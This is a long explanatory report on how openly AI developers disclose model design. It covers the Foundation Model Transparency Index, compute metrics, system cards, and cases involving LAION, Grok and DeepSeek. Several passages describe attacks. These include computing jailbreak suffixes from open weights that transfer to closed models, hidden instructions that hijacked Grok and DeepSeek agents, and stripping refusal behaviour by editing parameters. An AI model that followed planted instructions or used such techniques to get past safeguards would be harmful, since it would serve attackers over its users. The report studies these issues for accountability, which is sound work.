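Since none of the six pledges is known to require design information, developers largely decide how much of it to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what they publish. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began it in 2023, and in each edition they have scored leading companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A high score means that a company tells the public a lot, but its models may still be unsafe.

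### How the index works

The 2025 edition divides its indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover data, compute, training methods and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company responds to problems. Most facts about design fall in the upstream group, with a few in the middle group.

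For each indicator, Wan and colleagues wrote a definition, notes on what would earn the point, and an example of a good answer. Some indicators require only partial disclosure. Companies need to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, because in earlier editions companies had disclosed nothing on some topics. A company that rents its chips and doesn't know how much electricity they used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

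The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025 and asked each to report on its flagship model, answering all 100 indicators. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six on request, and could include facts they had never published. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

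The researchers wrote reports themselves for six important developers that had not sent one: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources separately. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found for eight.

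The agent did worst on upstream indicators, where it added almost nothing. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about design are usually deep inside a few documents, while facts about usage policies are spread across many web pages. The agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a newer agent would probably do better.

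Two researchers then separately scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The two scorers in the audit of the White House commitments had agreed on only about three-quarters of their decisions, which suggests that precise questions are easier to score than vague promises.

Every company received its draft scores, including the six that had not written a report, and had a week to send a first response. Many replied at length, and some asked for meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated 19 answers, and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's final score therefore depends partly on how much work it put into the exercise, but the exercise still makes new information public when a company discloses it to gain a point. Eight of the 13 companies now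 describe how they protect their model weights from theft, in some cases because the researchers asked.

### What the fall in the average means

| Edition | Companies | Who wrote the reports | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

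The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but nearly everything about the index changed between the two editions. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI companies became less transparent, although they may have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, interpreted the drop as a decline in transparency.

The 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 has a similar problem, because a good part of it came from asking companies directly. In 2023 the researchers looked for what companies had already published. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and released new information on about 17 indicators each, so the public did learn more.

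The 2025 indicators are stricter. Under the old wording, a company earned a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even one too broad to be useful. Under the new wording, the company must disclose which capabilities it specifically trained for during post-training. A company that published the same material in both years could therefore have lost points.

The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, down from about 55 the year before, so their average fell by five or six points rather than 17.

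Even that smaller figure mixes two ways of collecting information. Reports written by the researchers score about half as high as those written by companies, partly because the researchers cannot find facts that a company has never made public. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers wrote those for Anthropic and Mistral. The other seven companies' scores fell by only one or two points on average. Gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer nearly offset losses of 29 at Meta, 14 at OpenAI and fewer at Amazon, Google and AI21 Labs.

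Two companies that sell mainly to businesses, IBM and Writer, disclosed much more, while most of the better-known developers disclosed less, so the averages cannot show that the whole industry became more secretive. The stricter indicators may explain the smaller losses, but they are unlikely to explain Meta's, since IBM and Writer faced the same indicators.

The companies' individual answers are better evidence of lost information than their total scores. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had said that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its usage rules, while its card for o3 had far less on the subject.

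Other examples are less clear-cut. Meta had disclosed using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A year later it gave the type of chip and the total time, 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues treat this as a partial loss, although chip-hours are arguably more useful for estimating training compute. Much of Mistral's 37-point fall may reflect a different approach to releasing models, since its earlier flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not.

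Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The team contacted more companies the second time, but that accounts for only some of the drop, since only seven of the fourteen companies that wrote reports in 2024 did so again.

### What companies disclose about design

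A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about design, because every indicator has the same weight. Publishing the amount of training compute earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did.

Thirty of the indicators cover the sources and properties of the training data, compute, and basic information about the model. They leave out training methods and safeguards but include most of the other facts about design. The companies' scores on these 30 look very different from their totals:

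| Company | Total (of 100) | Training data (of 17) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
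| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned 67 of the 108 points that all 13 companies earned on the indicators about model design. The other ten averaged about four points out of a possible 30. Anthropic came fourth overall but disclosed less about design than DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba, which all scored lower in total. Anthropic's points came largely from its risk evaluations, safeguards and usage policies.

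Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on model information. To meet one of the four indicators in that group, a company must disclose all of a model's basic properties: the kinds of input and output it handles, its size, its components and its architecture. The other three cover a detailed description of the architecture, any models from which the model was derived, and the time and compute it needs for a set task. A company that lists the inputs and outputs but omits the size gets no credit, so some of the six may have disclosed something, but their customers still have very little information about the models they use.

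Five companies described their models' architecture in detail: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. The same five released the weights of their flagship models. No company with a closed flagship model, including Writer, earned the point for describing architecture. The two kinds of disclosure are probably linked, because nobody can run a downloaded model without knowing its architecture. For most of the five, the detail seems to be a by-product of releasing weights and could disappear if they stopped.

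Companies disclose even less about their training data. Eight earned none of the five points for describing its size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. Only IBM named the sources it licenses data from, although the press has widely covered licensing deals between AI developers and publishers.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they had used, either in the final training run or in total, including experiments. Nine companies earned a point for naming who provided their compute. Four of them, Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI, said they used their own machines and earned no other points on compute.

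IBM and Writer were also the only developers to disclose what their models cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, made up of $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for the final pre-training run, post-training and finding good training settings. Writer reported a cost of $7 million to $8 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That sum covers much more than training one model, but it suggests how small the best-documented models are compared with the largest ones.

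None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of a test also appears in a model's training data. A model that has already seen the questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. To measure the overlap, a developer searches its training data for the test questions and reports how many it finds. Outsiders cannot do this without the data. Twelve of the companies published test results, but readers have no good way to tell how much of any score comes from memory.

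This gap may exist because measuring overlap takes effort and can only make a company's results look worse. Trade secrecy is a less likely explanation, since a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a statement that 3% of a test's questions appeared in the training data.

### Company choice and shared pressure

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the index, and xAI's 14 is among the lowest. Wan and colleagues infer from such gaps that how much a company discloses depends more on its own choice than on pressures common to the industry. Lawsuits over training data and the commercial value of compute give every developer reasons to disclose less, which can explain why the average is low but cannot easily explain a range of 81 points. IBM disclosed almost everything despite these pressures, and nothing compelled xAI to disclose more.

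The researchers add that the gaps remain even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, the companies at the two extremes on upstream indicators. They write that in every large upstream category, at least one remaining company scores zero and another scores 90%. Their figures support this for how companies acquire data (AI21 Labs at 92%, xAI at zero) and for compute (Writer at 100%, Anthropic and OpenAI at zero). The figures don't support it for the properties of the data, where only IBM has disclosed much and the highest remaining score is Writer's 40%.

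IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so without greater harm to their business. Publishing may have been easier for IBM and Writer because they sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask for this information, and because their flagship models are not among the most capable, so rivals have less to gain from copying them.

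The largest developers also have similar scores. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all have totals between 31 and 46. On the 30 design indicators, OpenAI has one point, Amazon three, Anthropic four, Google five and Meta ten, and Meta's lead comes mostly from facts that accompany open weights. If each company decided independently how much to disclose, at least one would probably stand out. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one, which is a pressure they share. Individual choice seems a good explanation for why IBM differs from the frontier developers, but a poorer one for why the frontier developers disclose so little about design.

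Changes over time fit either view. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Both companies were evidently able to disclose more than they do now, but the pressure on them may have grown since then.

### Training compute in 2026

No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and the researchers matched several indicators to the official template for that summary. If data scores rise, this legal requirement will be the likely reason.

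The evidence for 2026 is less complete, but it also suggests that developers disclose little about model design. Stanford HAI reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of the most resource-intensive systems. Fudan University's summary of the same report adds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made only four fully open source.

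Missing figures can also distort the trends that researchers infer from the published ones. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion, according to Stanford HAI, while fewer companies report them. Researchers cannot tell from these counts whether the leading models have stopped growing or the developers of the largest ones have stopped disclosing their size.

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), an Our World in Data article, includes a chart of the compute used to train notable models since 1950. Companies reported some of the figures, but most are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

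Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the estimate could be 30 times too high or too low, the true figure may lie anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. The bottom of that range is only about three times what the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, on a budget of under $3 million, while the top is far more than a small developer could afford.

Ritchie and colleagues explain that AI models have improved partly because companies use more compute and partly because researchers have found better methods. Compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build, so progress that comes mainly from compute might slow down. Better methods don't have these limits, so progress that comes mainly from them could continue quickly and leave governments little time to react. When a new model is much better than the last, outsiders cannot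 tell which was responsible unless they know how much more compute the new model used. Compute estimates for each model are uncertain by a factor of 30, so outsiders often cannot be sure which of the two used more.

Companies already have these numbers and could publish them immediately. Ritchie and colleagues contrast this with recent statements from the companies' leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the same month that the public deserves to know what is going on. In its response to the index, Google said it withheld its figures because the amount of compute, together with the number of parameters, could help competitors work out its approach.

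Researchers can also estimate compute from a developer's chips and spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how much computing capacity OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for serving customers. Ownership records are not enough because some developers rent most of their capacity from other companies. These capacity estimates show the most compute a developer could have used for a training run, but not how much it did use, because the same capacity could go to one large run, many small experiments or serving customers.

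### New metrics about the pace of AI research

In September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for leading developers to coordinate on slowing down, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It measures how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic also explained its methods so that other developers could produce the same figures.

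The figure that attracted the most attention was Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic defines leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take, rather than collaborating with a person. Distinguishing the two is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic used its own models to do it. The change in the figure over time is probably more informative than its level, as long as the company keeps its method the same.

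EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%. These are shares without a total, so readers can't convert them into chips or FLOP. The week may also be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run started or finished around then, and a different definition of safety work could change the 6% considerably.

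The figures are still a step forward for Anthropic, which earned none of the nine compute points in 2025. One of the nine indicators covers how a developer allocates compute among its teams, and Anthropic has now disclosed part of that. But none of the three metrics describes the design of a particular model. They would help someone who worries that AI development is moving too fast for people to control, but not someone who wants to know why a model gives biased answers or whether its training data included a test.

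Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such access can give evaluators evidence that the public may not see. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR saw a good deal of non-public evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to redact any of it from the published version.

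METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

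Compute figures will need to withstand deliberate cheating if governments or rival companies are to rely on them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to produce these figures. Each company would keep a database of every job it runs, recording the chip-hours, type of chip, purpose and model involved. It would adjust for differences in chip power, sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable, and publish each category's share of its compute. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% under an agreed slowdown.

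Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version could not verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to exploit its loopholes, for instance by labeling a training experiment as customer service. They think further auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. This is an estimate for a system nobody has built, but the error is far smaller than a factor of 30. By comparison, Anthropic's figures for one week in July are far from something a regulator could enforce.

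### Whether longer system cards say more about design

The system card remains the main document that most developers publish about a new model, and some are now as long as a short book. Free Systems' *Model Cards* collects the system cards of 28 models that nine developers released between April 2025 and September 2026. It turns each into a trading card so readers can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, or about two hours of reading for an average reader.

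No study seems to have measured whether longer cards contain more about design, but individual cases suggest that they don't. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long but describes the training data as a proprietary mix, while IBM broke down the cost of its model in a single sentence. In the 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI were two of only four companies that published risk evaluations along with their models, yet together they earned one of eight possible points for model information.

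The extra pages mostly concern testing. As models become more capable, developers have more to test, including hacking skills and signs that a model is deceiving its overseers, and their own safety frameworks commit them to much of this work. They face no similar pressure to add facts about architecture or data. A card can double in length because its developer ran twice as many tests, without disclosing anything more about the model's design.

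A longer card can make the few facts about design harder to find. A researcher could test this by scoring the 28 cards on the 30 design indicators and comparing the scores with the cards' word counts. An AI agent could do most of the reading, but a person would need to check its work on data and compute, where the 2025 agent missed the most.

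## How disclosure helps outsiders find flaws

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a chatbot by asking it questions. Published design information helps only if it reveals flaws that such testing would miss or find later. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of access and the tests that each permits.

| Access | What the outsider has | What the outsider can do |
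|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test questions, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use those probabilities to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | An interface for analysing the model's internals, but no copy of the weights | Calculate attacks from the internals, study how the model represents ideas, train it further |
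| White-box | The weights | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, training methods, documentation, the developer's own test results | Audit the data, trace a fault to a decision, choose better tests |

### What testing alone can miss

Most of the design information that developers could publish is outside-the-box information. Someone who has the training recipe but not the model can't test how the model behaves, so this information is useful mainly to people who also have some access to the model or who want to examine the data itself.

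Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box testing is not enough. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which will cause trouble. They can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Testers who have a model's weights can calculate an attack instead of guessing. A program adds text to a request that the model refuses. It then uses the weights to work out which changes to the added text would make the model more likely to comply, makes a change, and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to type. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way on an open-weight model and then worked on the closed models too. One company's open release can therefore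 expose flaws in another company's closed model, to attackers as well as researchers.

Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can look for examples of pandering, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to detect, from the model's internal activity, whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program can't detect this, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so is unlikely to act on it. Detecting it wouldn't settle whether the model panders, because a model may represent a user's politics without pandering to them.

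*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit requires at least black-box testing. Black-box tests provide evidence about the actual system, while a document may describe something different from what users get. They also work on any kind of model, and auditors can easily repeat them. The two papers are compatible, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient. Together they imply that outsiders need both published documents and the ability to test the system to find flaws reliably.

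### Training data: the LAION-5B images

The strongest case for publishing training data is LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit LAION with more than 5.8 billion links to public web images and their accompanying text. Developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material and found many hundreds of known abuse images.

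David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied mainly on hashes, short codes calculated from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so an investigator can identify one of these images without looking at it. An ordinary hash matches only identical files, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match altered copies. Thiel then searched for images similar to the matches and used image-classification software to find new candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported the links to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian body confirmed matches where it could. The study identified 1,008 working links, about one in every 5.8 million entries.

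Black-box testing could not have established that the training data contained child sexual abuse images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, explain that US law prohibits people from deliberately generating such images, even to test a model. The output would also be ambiguous, because models can combine features from separate training images. In one experiment, they trained image models on separate pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses, and the models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses. An image generator could similarly combine lawful pictures of children with adult pornography, so its ability to produce abuse images would not show that its training data contained any.

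LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had compared the dataset's entries with lists of hashes, including over 16 million from two child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. These included all 1,008 of Thiel's links, and LAION thinks most of the others no longer worked.

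An earlier outside study made the cleaning easier. In early 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker might poison such a dataset by replacing the images behind its links. In response, LAION calculated a hash for every image, and it later used these hashes to find the abuse material without opening any files. During the cleaning, Human Rights Watch also reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of these reports but removed all the links.

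Repairing the models was harder. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but the removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Old copies of the dataset also remained in use. LAION urged people who had them to compare them with the new version and delete whatever LAION had removed.

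LAION published its data, but developers had trained popular models on it before Thiel examined it. 404 Media found chat messages showing that LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that their datasets might contain child sexual abuse material. LAION's filters missed some of it. Few outsiders could have checked for it, because child-protection organisations don't share their hash lists with the general public. This weakens LAION's defence of open data, which is that anyone can inspect it.

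Thiel himself doubted that LAION should have released the dataset as it did. He told Fortune (2023) that competition had led developers to rush generative AI projects to market, and that a scrape of the whole web should have stayed within research, or at least received far more scrutiny before release. This is a reasonable objection to publishing unchecked data, but it doesn't support keeping data secret after a developer has trained a model on it. A closed dataset scraped from the same web could contain the same images without anyone outside the company knowing.

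A developer can provide part of this benefit by naming its data sources. People could connect the fault in LAION's data to Stable Diffusion and the first version of Google's Imagen because they knew those models had used LAION's data. If a developer says only that it used "public web data", outsiders can't tell whether a fault in a known dataset affects its models.

### System prompts: Grok in 2025

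In February 2025, X users noticed that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could read the instruction because xAI left the prompt visible. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin told users that an employee had added it without approval and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. A black-box tester might have noticed that Grok avoided certain sources, but would have had trouble showing that someone at xAI had instructed it to.

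In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide* reports that the company did not disclose what the employee had changed. The only evidence of the change was Grok's own description of its instructions, and chatbots often make up such details. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This voluntary commitment to disclose part of the system's design was tested within two months.

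Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that users had noticed more conservative answers. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI, attributed these answers to the new prompt, which told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased. Grok also posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler that day, and xAI paused Grok's replies in the evening. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) guessed that the cause was the line about the media and another that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them.

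xAI's post-mortem a few days later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. Late on 7 July, a change to the code had added some old instructions to the prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. It blamed an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and others that made Grok match the tone of the post it was answering. With these lines in place, Grok tended to repeat and amplify the hateful views of the users it was replying to.

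Willison notes that these instructions did not appear in the prompts xAI had published. He had read the published text carefully and offered his explanation only as a guess, but he had studied the wrong text. xAI restored the published line about politically incorrect claims on 15 July, which suggests that it didn't consider that line the main cause. The incident supports the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that documents can't replace tests of the real system. Willison recommended that xAI's public copy update automatically whenever the company changes the prompt, because the manual process had failed. Outsiders would then have less reason to doubt that the public copy matched the real prompt.

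Published prompts helped *The New York Times* test how xAI's changes to them affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using the prompts that xAI had used at different times. The old prompts let them roughly recreate earlier versions of Grok, whereas a black-box tester can examine only the current one. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that, by 11 July, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left. A version for businesses, which had no such prompt, gave more neutral answers.

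This is good evidence that xAI's edits changed Grok's politics and that the company only partly controlled the result. The comparison assumes that the published prompts were the ones in use, which was not always true in July.

### Training methods: what a prompt cannot explain

Willison also relays an objection from Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt could not have pushed other companies' chatbots into praising Hitler. If Bicking is right, the more serious fault was in how xAI had trained Grok, and the prompt only exposed it. Outsiders had little information to check this. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, that same week without a model card.

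Knowing how a model was trained could help testers choose where to look. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that trained its model on feedback from an unrepresentative group. An auditor who knew this could test for biases the group might have passed on. Auditors can also judge a fix better if they have the data used to make it and the model's weights from before and after. Without these, they can see that the model now passes a test, but not whether the developer corrected the fault or only trained the model to avoid the test questions.

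The evidence that disclosing training methods helps outsiders find flaws is weaker than the evidence for disclosing training data. Casper and colleagues mostly describe what auditors could do with the information, and it is hard to find clear cases where outsiders identified a fault by reading about a training method. In its post-mortem, xAI admitted an error in detail, but the error was in the prompt, so the post-mortem doesn't show what outsiders could do with a frank account of a training mistake. Such an account would probably be valuable, because many training mistakes can produce the same bad answer, and people who see only the answer can't tell which mistake caused it.

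### Published safety tests

A developer's own test results can show outsiders what it has not tested. If a system card covers attacks in English thoroughly but omits other languages, a researcher with limited time should start with those languages. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws involving less widely used languages among those that outsiders discovered after release, though this doesn't show that a system card led anyone to them.

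Outsiders can also repeat a developer's tests to check the results, but they rarely do. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

A difference of that size could mean that a developer exaggerated its model's safety or ability, or that the two parties used different settings. Outsiders often can't rule out the second explanation because so few reports include the settings. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the details needed to repeat the test, while the developers supplied none. If developers published the exact prompts and settings, outsiders could find out which explanation was correct, with little burden on the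 developer.

### Open weights: tests of DeepSeek's models

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. In a simulated environment, agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, for example by sending phishing emails.

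These are serious flaws, but open weights may have had little to do with finding them. CAISI tested the models by giving them inputs and recording what they did, and it ran the tests on closed models such as GPT-5 as well. The main advantage of open weights here is that others can repeat the work on the same model. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers need continued access to a model that doesn't change, while a company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time. Repeating the work matters more than usual here because the US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can repeat only some of the tests, since CAISI also used private benchmarks.

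Open weights were more useful for explaining DeepSeek's political censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that used only DeepSeek's programming interface (API). In February and March 2025, the researchers submitted Mandarin prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics, along with 20 neutral ones for comparison. Sometimes the API returned an error message instead of an answer. The researchers could document the censorship, but they couldn't tell from an error message whether the model itself would have refused.

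People who had downloaded DeepSeek's weights could investigate how the model was censored. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's official app uses filters on the company's servers to interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The model's training also affected what it would say. Independent groups changed this trained behaviour without retraining the model from scratch. One method removed the parameters most associated with censorship. The edited model reportedly answered sensitive questions without refusing, and its benchmark scores barely fell.

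Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed chatbot refuses to answer, a researcher can't easily tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined, or the interface cut off the reply. The cause affects how hard the problem is to fix, because a company can change a filter quickly but may need to retrain a model.

Open weights also let outsiders repair a flaw themselves. It is unclear whether DeepSeek changed anything in response to these findings, but a business that objected to the censorship could use an edited version of the model. This didn't help people who used the official app, and similar editing could remove safeguards that most people would want to keep.

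### Serious flaws found without design information

Outsiders can sometimes discover a fault in training data by looking only at a model's output. In early 2024, Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney had not published its training data, but Southen and Marcus didn't need it to recognise close imitations of familiar pictures. This method works best for famous images, because people can't recognise a copy of a picture they have never seen.

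Simple questions also exposed a fault in Grok 4 within days of its release in July 2025. When Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur, asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok searched for Musk's opinion before answering. The news agency AFP got a similar result with a question about colonising Mars, according to Space Daily. Both could see this because the product displayed some of its research steps. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

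Published prompts helped people explain why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok 4's official prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison therefore suggested that the model had learned that Musk owns xAI and treated his views as relevant. xAI later gave much the same explanation. Reading the prompt led Willison to the right answer this time, although his guess about the antisemitic posts had apparently been wrong.

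Some flaws are obvious to anyone who sees the output, even without design information. In January 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images on X within days. Design information might still help to explain why xAI's safeguards failed to stop this.

### Reporting flaws: bug bounties and safe harbours

Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. In December 2024, Willison wrote about the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had shown that attackers could hide instructions in material Grok reads to manipulate its answers or leak information. Rehberger had reported the problems privately to xAI and answered its questions for several weeks. He published his findings after the company closed all the reports as "Informational". In February 2025, another user, Fabian Stelzer, showed that instructions hidden in posts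 on X could still control Grok's replies.

LAION complained that it heard about the Stanford findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. With earlier notice, LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish. This gives a responsible developer time to act, and researchers can still threaten to publish if a developer does nothing.

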